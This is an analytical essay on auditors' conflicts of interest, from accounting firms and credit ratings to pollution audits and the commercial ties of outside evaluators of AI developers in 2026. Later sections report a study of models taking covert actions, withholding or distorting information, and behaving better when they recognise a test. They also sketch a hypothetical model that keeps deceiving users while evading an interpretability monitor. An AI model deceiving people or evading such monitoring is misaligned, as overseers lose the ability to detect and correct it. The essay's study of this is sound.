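In 2019 Britain's competition authority recommended an operational split, in which each of the Big Four would keep both its audit and consulting businesses but run its British audit practice separately. KPMG had already said it would stop selling other services to the largest listed companies it audited, and it gave its audit division more separate management. PwC also planned a practice devoted to external audit. In July 2020 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, set out principles for all four firms to meet by June 2024. Each audit practice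 was to have its own board with independent members and a separate profit and loss account. Audit partners' pay was to depend above all on the quality of their audits, and as a group they were not to persistently take more profit than the audit practice earned.

The last rule makes any subsidy visible. Suppose a firm has 400 audit partners who earn £200 million in total profit and 600 consulting partners who earn £600 million (invented figures). If all of them share equally, each gets £800,000. If each business keeps its own profit, an audit partner gets £500,000 and a consulting partner £1 million. To restore the audit partners' pay, the audit practice would have to earn another £120 million by raising fees or cutting costs, and cutting costs could mean less work on each audit. If the audit practice paid an artificially low price for the consultants it borrows, part of the subsidy would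 stay hidden.

Separating a firm's audit and consulting businesses should make it harder for consulting partners to decide how the firm pays or promotes its auditors. But both businesses keep the same owners and name, so an audit partner may still worry about upsetting a company that the consultants hope to win as a client. Better inspection results since 2020 would not prove that separation works. All four firms separated over the same years, so there is no similar firm to compare them with, and the regulator was also pressing them to improve their audits in other ways.

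EY considered going further and splitting into two companies. Bloomberg Tax's *Big Four consulting revenues trump audit fees* describes the plan as partly an attempt to fend off regulators after a record $100 million settlement over ethics violations. A separate consulting company could also have sold freely to EY's audit clients. EY abandoned the plan in April 2023 after its American leaders rejected it. They and the plan's supporters had disagreed over how much of the tax practice should stay with the auditors, who need tax specialists for their audits. The consulting side wanted the same specialists because they bring in profitable work of their own.

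## Evidence from credit ratings, vehicle inspections and pollution audits

Researchers who study company audits rarely learn whether the accounts were right, so they rely on indirect measures such as unusual accruals. Credit ratings, vehicle tests and pollution audits are easier to check. Researchers can see whether a company with a good rating repays its debts, and an engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney a few days after an audit. Many companies also have ratings from two or more agencies at once, whereas a company normally has one auditor. If only one of those agencies sells the company consulting, researchers can compare its rating with another agency's rating from the same year. This comparison holds constant the company's growth, debts and management, which complicate studies of audit fees.

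### Indian rating agencies and the companies they advised

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The best grade is AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB and so on, and most grades are divided into three steps called notches (A+, A and A-, for example). The borrower usually pays for the rating, and many agencies also sell borrowers other services. In May 2010 India's securities regulator ordered agencies to publish what share of their income from each rated company came from services other than ratings.

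Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies and five rating agencies from 2010 to 2015. Three of the agencies also sold non-rating services, and 473 companies bought such services during that period. Non-rating services at Indian agencies include risk management, computer services and management consulting.

Companies that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than other companies, after adjusting for industry. Most of this gap is probably not due to bias, because strong companies buy more of these services. AAA clients bought them in about 31% of cases, and clients rated below BBB- in fewer than 1%. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year, and adjusted for some agencies being more generous than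 others. The agency that sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than the other agencies did.

An average of 0.3 notches could mean that three clients in ten gained a whole notch and the other seven gained nothing. One notch can matter a great deal to a company near a threshold. Indian mutual funds, for example, may not buy debt rated below BBB-. Baghai and Becker found gaps of roughly one notch among companies that an agency with no consulting contract had rated just below BBB- or AA-. They advise caution about this result because they selected the companies by rating. If one agency has rated a company unusually low by chance, any other agency's rating will tend to be higher.

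Companies that paid more also got better ratings, but the relationship is weaker than the paper suggests. Baghai and Becker say that doubling the fee goes with about 0.4 notches. Their regression, however, uses the natural logarithm of one plus the fee in millions of rupees. The median buyer paid 0.52 million rupees, so for that company the coefficient of about 0.4 implies

0.4 × (ln 2.04 − ln 1.52) ≈ 0.12 notches

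The median fee was also small, roughly $7,600 at the paper's exchange rate. An agency trying to maximize its profits would be unlikely to risk its reputation for that amount. The fee may have mattered more to a particular analyst or office, or the agency may have hoped for larger sales later. The fee may also indicate a close relationship that brought the agency other income, and Baghai and Becker acknowledge that their results don't necessarily mean that other services play a special role.

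The agencies placed their consultants in separate subsidiaries and had written policies to protect the analysts from commercial pressure. All the agencies say that these firewalls remove the conflict, according to an opinion column in Business Standard. The gap in ratings appeared despite these measures, which is a reason to doubt that separate teams are enough.

A company considering a merger can pay a rating agency to say what its rating would be afterwards. If the merger goes ahead, the agency has to issue the actual rating after already telling the company what to expect, a problem that a firewall could hardly solve. Robin Monro-Davies, then chief executive of the agency Fitch, said in 2001 that his firm had looked at offering the service and "saw the potential conflicts", but Fitch began selling it the following year.

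### Later defaults and the possibility that the agencies knew more

A higher rating may reflect knowledge spillover rather than bias: consultants may learn that a company is safer than it looks, which would make the agency's rating more accurate than its rivals'. Baghai and Becker point out that new information should be bad news about as often as good, so it can't by itself explain why ratings were higher on average. But companies with hidden strengths might buy consulting so that the agency would discover those strengths, or the advice might make a company safer in ways that other agencies hadn't yet noticed.

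Among companies with the same rating, the default rate in the following year was about one percentage point higher for those that bought other services. The average for the whole sample was 3.8%. Under both explanations, companies that bought consulting should have defaulted no more often than others with the same rating, and perhaps less often.

The default evidence is useful against the idea that the agencies simply knew more, but it comes from a weaker comparison than the one between agencies. Each company has only one default outcome, whichever agency rated it, so Baghai and Becker had to compare different companies. No company rated AA or AAA defaulted, and about two-thirds of the cases with consulting were in those two grades, so the result depends on the remaining third. The paper's most striking estimate, a default rate 12 percentage points higher among clients rated below BBB-, comes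 from only about 45 yearly observations.

The gap in defaults also looks too large for the gap in ratings. In this sample, 0.8% of companies rated A defaulted, compared with 2.3% of those rated BBB, a difference of 1.5 percentage points over three notches. A rating that is 0.3 notches too high should therefore mean about 0.15 points of extra default risk, or perhaps 0.3 points for companies close to the BB grade. Among companies rated BBB- or better, Baghai and Becker found a gap of about 0.7 points between those that bought consulting and those that didn't, which shrank to 0.5 and lost statistical significance in their strictest comparison. Some of the gap may therefore reflect other differences between the two groups.

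Baghai and Becker could not tell whether agencies favoured good customers or whether companies used the consulting to learn how to manipulate the agency's models. They consider the question a distraction because investors get a less accurate rating either way. But the answer affects the choice of remedy, because penalties for favouritism won't stop companies from manipulating the models.

Their comparison also can't rule out that companies gave consulting work to whichever agency already rated them most favorably. If two agencies disagree about a company for reasons unrelated to consulting, its managers may prefer to deal with the more optimistic one. The consulting agency would then have the higher rating, and its clients might default more often than their ratings suggested, even if the consulting hadn't affected the ratings. Accounting researchers face the same difficulty with opinion-shopping.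 The study is still better evidence than most work on audit fees, because it removes differences between companies from its main comparison and checks the ratings against something the agencies didn't control.

### Vehicle tests and the incentive to sell the remedy

The usual concern about auditors that sell other services is that they will be too lenient, but a garage that both tests and repairs cars may be tempted to be too strict, because it can fail a sound car and charge the driver for a repair. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, describes this as a feature of "diagnosis-cure" markets, such as car repair and health care, in which the seller who identifies the problem also sells the treatment.

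Hubbard examined records of individual emissions tests in California and found that drivers could generally give garages and their inspectors an incentive to help cars pass. They did this mainly by taking their business elsewhere. In Hubbard (2002), *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage where they had passed than to one where they had failed. An earlier working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, estimated that an independent garage that failed one more car a month would lose 5.6 tests a month in the long run, and that service stations and new-car dealers would lose fewer.

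These figures help explain when a garage would prefer to fail a car. Suppose, with invented profits, that a garage earns $20 per test and that half of the drivers who fail have the repair done there. One extra failure a month loses the garage 5.6 tests, which costs it $112. If it earns $150 on the average repair, the extra failure brings in $75, so the garage does better by passing the car. Failing the car becomes more profitable if the average repair earns $300, because the extra failure then brings in $150.

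The same garage can be too strict and then too lenient with the same car. It may fail the car at first to sell a repair. At the retest, which is a case of self-review, it may pass the car even if the repair didn't work, because another failure would expose its own poor workmanship.

To isolate the effect of selling repairs, researchers could compare garages that repair cars with stations that only test them. Failure rates alone could mislead, because wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out. In an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 cars should fail. A test-only station fails 15 of them and wrongly passes five. A garage that sells repairs wrongly passes eight dirty cars for its regular customers and wrongly fails eight clean ones, so it fails the correct number of cars but misjudges 16, compared with five at the test-only station. A fair comparison would need an independent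 retest of a sample of cars from each kind of station. It would also have to allow for differences between the cars, since a state might send its oldest vehicles to the test-only stations.

Studies of company audits mostly test for leniency, so they could miss a bias toward reporting too many problems. An auditor that also sells help with weak financial controls has a reason to overstate the weaknesses it finds. If some clients received overly harsh reports while others received overly lenient ones, the errors could cancel out on average, and a study might find no effect.

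### Competition and who the customer is

If customers reward leniency, adding inspectors may make inspections worse. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The researchers argue that the danger is greatest where firms can't compete freely on price, because leniency is then one of the few ways they can attract customers.

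Inspection stations aren't scattered at random, so differences between cars could explain part of the pattern. A city with many stations may also have newer vehicles that deserve to pass. Those differences don't explain the lost customers as easily. A driver whose car fails has more alternatives in a crowded market, so a nearby rival can easily profit from the first station's honesty.

A study of shareholder voting suggests that competition can also have the opposite effect. Proxy advisers tell pension funds and other investors how to vote at company meetings. The largest, ISS, also sells consulting to companies. Li (2016) describes *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, published in *Management Science*, as the first study of whether serving both investors and companies creates conflicts of interest.

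Slides from ECGI, a European research institute on corporate governance, summarise the 2013 working paper behind the article. In the year after a rival adviser, Glass Lewis, began to cover a company, the share of management proposals that ISS supported there fell by two percentage points. ISS may have been too friendly to managers until investors could compare its advice with a competitor's. But according to the slides, the working paper did not test the conflict directly, because the data were lacking. A direct test would have had to compare companies that bought consulting from ISS with companies that didn't. The two-point fall across all companies could have come from better research by ISS under competitive pressure, with consulting playing no part.

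The two results are compatible because the customers want different things. Drivers choose the inspection station and want to pass, so competition rewards lenient stations. Investors who buy voting advice usually want it to be accurate, so a rival adviser can win business by being stricter with managers. Company auditing falls between the two, since managers influence the choice of auditor but investors use the audit report.

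Proxy advisers may also have an incentive to be harsh, because a company that fears a recommendation against its proposals may buy consulting from the adviser to learn how to avoid one. In an appendix to the article, Li gives the example of Axcelis Technologies, a semiconductor equipment maker. Axcelis complained that ISS opposed its employee share plan nine days before the 2013 annual meeting, even though the company had kept the plan within ISS's standard. This is only Axcelis's account, and ISS may have had other reasons, but it shows why a company might think consulting is worth the price even if the adviser never made a threat.

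### The Gujarat pollution audits

The most direct way to stop customers from rewarding leniency is to take away their choice of auditor. Researchers tried this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which has required yearly pollution audits of many of its dirtiest factories since 1996. Normally the factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. The rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row with one factory, and a firm could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

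These safeguards had not worked. Auditors and factories told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

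Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009 and covered 473 factories. They chose about half at random and made four changes to the audits there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. These are back-checks.
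- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment the researchers ran back-checks there too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with a second measurement under both systems.

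Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported that 73% of factories emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run cleaner that day. But a factory can't easily control its smoke precisely enough to stay just under the limit, and the back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Invented readings are a better explanation, because a figure just under the limit satisfies the customer without looking suspiciously good.

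The new system made the reports much more accurate. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system reported roughly 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the back-checks. Under the new system, the figures were about 67% and 62%. The gap, which measures false reports of compliance, shrank by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new one. The result therefore isn't explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. The same firms could evidently report more honestly when their pay and choice of clients no longer depended on the factory.

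About six months after the last audit, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the reduction in air pollution was not statistically significant. The 0.21 estimate depends heavily on a few factories with extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

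The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for factories far above the limits. A factory slightly above them therefore had little reason to spend money on reducing its pollution.

The experiment tested the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor, but not the effect of selling other services. In terms of the earlier inequality, the changes made an honest report less likely to lose the auditor work and a false one more likely to be discovered. Random assignment would not have protected any consulting income from the audited firm. The result still shows that commercial pressure can distort even physical measurements, which leave much less room for honest disagreement than most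 accounting estimates.

Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some not to work on their own. For instance, if auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, a factory could still secretly pay its auditor extra. With back-checks alone, factories would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

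Two further results give limited evidence about the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution at factories under that system fell for most of the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second. The change in pay may explain the jump, but something else could have happened at the same time. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a back-check at one of their other clients, which suggests that the risk of exposure had an effect of its own.

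Payment from a central fund also differs from payment by the people who use the reports. Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, told the SEC in 2002 to separate ratings from consulting. The SEC later sanctioned it for falsely claiming not to know its clients' investment positions. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports an experiment in which investor-paid agencies were likely to favour the positions of the clients who paid them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were expected to scrutinise the rating. A regulator that makes investors pay instead of companies may therefore create a different conflict of interest.

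### How the studies compare

| Commercial tie or pressure | Outcome checked | Direction of bias | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agency sells the company other services (Baghai and Becker) | Other agencies' ratings of the same company; later defaults | Too favourable | Fairly strong for ratings, weaker for defaults; companies chose which agency to hire |
| Garage tests cars and may sell repairs (Hubbard) | Individual test results; whether drivers return | Towards passing, though profitable repairs could push towards failing | Moderate; detailed records, but the effect of selling repairs is not isolated |
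| Test station has many competitors (Bennett and colleagues) | Pass rates; customers lost after a failure | Towards passing | Moderate; very large sample, but stations are not placed at random |
| Proxy adviser sells companies consulting (Li) | Voting advice before and after a rival arrives | Possibly towards managers; harsh advice could also sell consulting | Weak in the 2013 draft, which did not compare clients with other companies |
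| Factory chooses and pays its auditor (Duflo and colleagues) | Second measurements; later pollution | Too favourable | Strong for the whole package, weak for its separate parts; no test of other services |

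## What the firms that evaluate AI developers also sell, buy and own

The organisations that began evaluating AI developers from the inside in 2026 often have more at stake than Gujarat's pollution auditors, to whom a factory could offer little beyond the next year's fee. That September two frontier AI developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), promised to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a developer, ideally with access like an employee's. By December Anthropic had appointed Accenture and METR, and OpenAI had appointed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

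### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture is a consulting company that installs new technology for businesses and governments. Anthropic named it as the first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), checking whether models act as their developer intends, and testing the safeguards around them.

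Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, an average of at least $200 million a year. These sums aren't comparable with Brundage and colleagues' far lower estimates of what an audit costs, because the money is meant to build a business that Accenture can offer to other developers, and Anthropic may spend some of its share on other evaluators. Press accounts of the deal give no separate figure for what Anthropic pays Accenture.

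Accenture's own investment of a billion also ties it to AI developers, much as a cheap first audit ties an auditor to its client in DeAngelo's argument. Accenture can recover the money only if AI developers keep hiring it as an evaluator, and there are very few frontier developers.

The rest of the business between the two companies is older. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice that helps companies adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers were to use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's largest deployment ever. The companies also planned a joint product for heads of IT departments and a centre inside Accenture, funded by both, to design more products. Anthropic had already announced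 training for more than 1,400 Accenture engineers under an earlier agreement that also included Amazon's cloud business. Accenture now also advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform launched with Anthropic.

These announcements show that the business exists, but not how much money it brings in. Readers can safely infer that Accenture pays Anthropic for Claude Code and that customers pay Accenture for Claude projects, but outsiders can't tell from the announcements how profitable either arrangement is. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, Accenture confirmed that the deal lasts three years but wouldn't discuss the financial terms.

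A three-year partnership from December 2025 would end in December 2028, but the evaluation programme would run until 2031. If both companies keep to these dates, they will negotiate over renewing the partnership while Accenture is evaluating Anthropic's models. Causholli and colleagues were worried about negotiations during an audit.

To judge the evaluators' independence, it would be more useful to know how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic, and whether anyone who supervises the evaluators earns a bonus from the business group's sales, than to know Accenture's total revenue. Accenture takes in tens of billions of dollars a year and could easily survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but Andersen could also have survived losing Enron's fees.

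### What a harsh report could cost Accenture

Accenture could lose money after a harsh report even if Anthropic took the criticism well, because other companies might read it and cancel their Claude projects.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Accenture earns $500 million a year in profit from 1,000 Claude projects of equal size, and that a harsh report leads 200 customers to stop using Claude. If all 200 cancel their projects, Accenture loses $100 million a year. If 150 of them instead ask Accenture to build the same thing on another developer's model, it loses only $25 million.

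Accenture is well placed to move customers in this way. TechInformed reports that eight days before the Anthropic deal, Accenture and OpenAI announced a deal to equip tens of thousands of Accenture staff with ChatGPT, which also made OpenAI one of Accenture's primary AI partners. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic than a consultancy with a single supplier. But people trained on Claude would need time to learn another system, and Anthropic could choose another firm for its next joint product.

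Selling Claude projects also gives Accenture an incentive to look hard for some problems. A bank whose data leaks through a Claude-based system will probably blame the company that installed it, so Accenture gains if its evaluators find the flaw first. It gains most if Anthropic then fixes the flaw quietly. In DeAngelo's terms, this incentive raises the chance that Accenture finds a problem more than the chance that it reports the problem publicly. It may not raise either chance for an unreleased model that behaves badly inside Anthropic, since no customer is using it.

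### Anthropic's reasons and the safeguards so far

Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm's "understanding of how enterprises use AI in practice" informs its approach to safety, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This argument from knowledge spillover is fair for some of the work, since a consultancy that has installed Claude at many companies should know how employees get around its safeguards. It is less clear why that knowledge would help Faculty judge whether a model in training has learned to hide its mistakes.

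Anthropic also acknowledged that the funding was not ideal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Until then, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, contrasted Anthropic's long-term view on funding with the deal and noted that Accenture was already Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment.

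Paying Accenture for now is defensible if the alternative was to wait years for a public fund. But the fund would replace only the evaluation fee. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture probably could not meet that condition.

Anthropic published its own conditions in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists one of them as real independence, with no shares in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it. Whether Accenture meets this condition depends on how much business counts as dependence. It passes easily if its business with Anthropic is measured against the size of the whole company, but might not if that business is measured against the size of Faculty or the business group.

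Faculty's work was still at an early stage in October, and it had more limited access and publication rights than METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters story in which Anthropic said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. If this applies to Faculty, Anthropic has commercial leverage over Faculty and could also block its reports.

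The clearest disclosed safeguard is that the agreement isn't exclusive. Anthropic can use other evaluators, whose findings might reveal that one was too lenient, and Accenture can earn evaluation fees elsewhere. Accenture may have a barrier between Faculty and the business group, but the press accounts don't mention one. A barrier would be worth having, but judging by the Indian rating agencies, it might not be enough.

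### METR's funding policy

METR, by contrast, has no consulting contract or resale business to protect. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic's announcement of the Accenture deal described METR as a possible evaluator that would use its own funding. Six METR employees have since moved into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic supplies their computers and desks, which they could hardly work without.

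The policy, as reported, covers developers and their executives but doesn't mention investors in AI companies, whom critics have focused on. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues more broadly that billionaires invest in AI companies while also funding charities that support the supposedly independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to help map these links and invites corrections, so individual links need checking.

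According to Bak-Coleman's second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was discussing a job there at the time, and another METR researcher was credited on a report covering OpenAI soon after leaving that company. These cases show that an evaluator's staff can have personal reasons to please a developer even under a strict policy on money. Neither case involves METR selling anything or shows that METR changed a finding.

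The assessment provides a little evidence about METR's conduct. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the assessment's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown, though perhaps less so because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors tend to like rapid progress. One of Anthropic's founders also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The assessment is therefore a poor test of whether METR would publish something Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet.

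### Apollo Research and Transluce

OpenAI announced its four assessors in November 2026. Critics mostly objected to the assessors' access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both describe that access as narrower than OpenAI had promised. The assessors' funding has received less attention. METR's policy rules out a fee from OpenAI, but it is unclear whether OpenAI pays the other three. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests, according to the announcement as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

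Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them. Six of its people are working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether training gave OpenAI's models a reason to subvert the company's controls, whether the models have tried to, and whether OpenAI could detect it in their reasoning.

Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on almost the same problem. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that the two organisations built together for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They also developed a method that trains models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. In their tests, the method reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

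It is unknown whether OpenAI used this method or these tests on the models that Apollo is now assessing. If it did, Apollo is partly judging its own work. The collaboration must have taught Apollo a lot about where such methods fail, and the 2025 publication openly reported that rare but serious failures remained and that models may behave better when they recognise a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but it was easier for Apollo to report such problems in an experiment than it would be to report them in the safeguards on a product that OpenAI is about to release.

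Other outside groups besides Apollo have built tests with a developer. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* describes a programme Anthropic launched in July 2024, offering to pay outside organisations to create tests of dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. An organisation that sells a developer a test and later uses it in an evaluation has little reason to question the test's quality.

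Transluce reviews the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended. Its first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with wider access. METR and OpenAI had likewise agreed only provisionally on a second assessment. A planned follow-up resembles a hoped-for sale, even if no fee is involved, because OpenAI can decide not to go ahead with it.

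Bak-Coleman also reports two personal links. A co-author of a Transluce report on OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor in OpenAI's safety document for that model. A member of METR's board was once a founding adviser to Transluce. The second link is minor by itself, but it weakens any claim that agreement between METR and Transluce comes from two unconnected organizations.

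### Goodfire

Goodfire has the most complicated position of the four. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and has built a software platform for it. Its researchers will use that platform at OpenAI to monitor training, find undesired behaviour and help correct it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for the results is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. A post on thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work.

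The comment is fair, because the audit and the other service are almost the same activity here. Suppose Goodfire's platform detects an internal signal that appears when a model is about to deceive a user. OpenAI changes the training until the signal disappears, and Goodfire checks the new model with the same platform. The model may have become honest, or it may deceive users in a way that no longer produces the signal. Goodfire would have trouble telling the difference, and if it found that the deception had continued, it would have to admit that its advice hadn't worked. The example is hypothetical, but it assumes only the roles that OpenAI has announced.

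Goodfire may also want to show that its platform is useful, which would give it an incentive to find problems that the platform can help fix. This may not harm OpenAI's engineers, who can check whether a suggested fix works, but it is more of a concern for outsiders who read the results as an independent assessment.

Bak-Coleman points out that Goodfire also has a tie to a rival of OpenAI, because Anthropic invested in its April 2025 funding round. He says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he doesn't assume that it still holds the shares. If it does, its interests conflict, because it would gain as a competitor from a damaging report on OpenAI but as a shareholder from OpenAI becoming a satisfied long-term customer of Goodfire. A small shareholder usually can't dictate a company's findings, so disclosing the size of the stake and any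 rights attached to it would largely settle whether Anthropic could.

The newsletter cites a report in The Information that OpenAI looked into buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's managers value their independence, but an offer of that size would be hard for them to forget. A hypothetical founder with 10% of the shares would receive $500 million from a $5 billion sale, far more than any plausible assessment fee. A rule that covered only payments between the two companies would not cover such an offer.

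### Consultancies and accounting firms

Accenture is unlikely to remain the only consultancy with this kind of conflict, because AI developers reach many of their business customers through consultancies. Bain, for example, has given Claude to all its employees and uses it in projects for clients. Its current agreement with Anthropic covers deployment, not auditing. If Bain began evaluating Anthropic's models, it would be both a customer of the company under review and a sales channel for it.

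The conflicts of interest of an accounting firm that sells AI assurance (a paid opinion on whether an AI system works as claimed) depend largely on who the client is. Suppose the firm installs a Claude-based system for assessing loans at a bank and later gives the bank an opinion on whether the system treats applicants fairly. The bank is the audited firm, and Anthropic pays nothing. The accounting firm is still reviewing its own installation, and an adverse opinion could hurt its sales of similar systems to other banks. If a different firm had installed the system, the accounting firm would not be reviewing its own work, but it might still hesitate to publish a flaw in Claude if it sold other Claude-based services.

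### Cloud companies that host models and own shares in developers

The largest sums pass between developers and the companies that supply their computing power. InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία στην AI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon. Amazon and Google had announced investments in Anthropic in 2023, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their customers.

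If one of these companies tested a developer's models and published the results, it could at the same time sell the developer computing, sell the developer's product to others, own part of the developer and supply some of the security under review. Its shares could easily matter most. In an invented example, a cloud company owns 5% of a developer worth $400 billion and makes $1 billion a year in profit from hosting it. A harsh report that cut the developer's value by 2% would cost the cloud company $400 million, while losing a tenth of the hosting profit would cost it $100 million a year.

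Microsoft's ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI might stop it from favouring either. They would also give it an interest in the public believing that frontier models in general are safe. However, a cloud company can see how thousands of customers use a model and where it fails, which very few outside evaluators can. Its own reputation would also suffer if a model on its servers caused a disaster, so its private tests may be strict even where its public statements are cautious.

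In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's already released models, and both published the results. A competitor has a motive to find faults, but when the testing is mutual, it also has a motive to be lenient, because the other company is reporting on its models too.

None of these arrangements involves a firm certifying a model or cloud service that it supplies. Accenture comes closest, but it installs Claude and did not build it, and Anthropic describes Accenture's role as evaluation, not certification. Such certification may exist elsewhere in the industry, but here it is only a hypothetical case, in which a cloud company certifies the safety of a model that runs on its servers and whose safety depends partly on the company's security.

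### The evaluators' ties in December 2026

| Evaluator | Audit role | Other business or ties | Direction of payment | Disclosed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty) | Tests Anthropic's models and safeguards | Installs Claude for customers, uses Claude Code, develops joint products; also a partner of OpenAI | Anthropic pays for the evaluation; Accenture presumably pays for Claude; customers pay Accenture | Non-exclusive agreement; Anthropic's general condition that evaluators be financially independent |
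| METR | Assesses risks at Anthropic; examines a large training run at OpenAI | Some staff and donor links to developers | No developer pays, by METR's policy | Funding policy; right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public |
| Apollo Research | Assesses whether OpenAI's models could subvert its controls | Built tests and a training method with OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI supplies computing power | OpenAI may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |
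| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Further assessment intended for 2027 | Unclear; OpenAI supplies computing power | None reported for commercial ties |
| Goodfire | Monitors OpenAI's training runs and helps correct faults | Uses its own platform; Anthropic invested in 2025; reported takeover approach from OpenAI | Unclear; Anthropic paid for shares in 2025 | None reported for commercial ties |

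## Whether the findings carry over to AI safety audits

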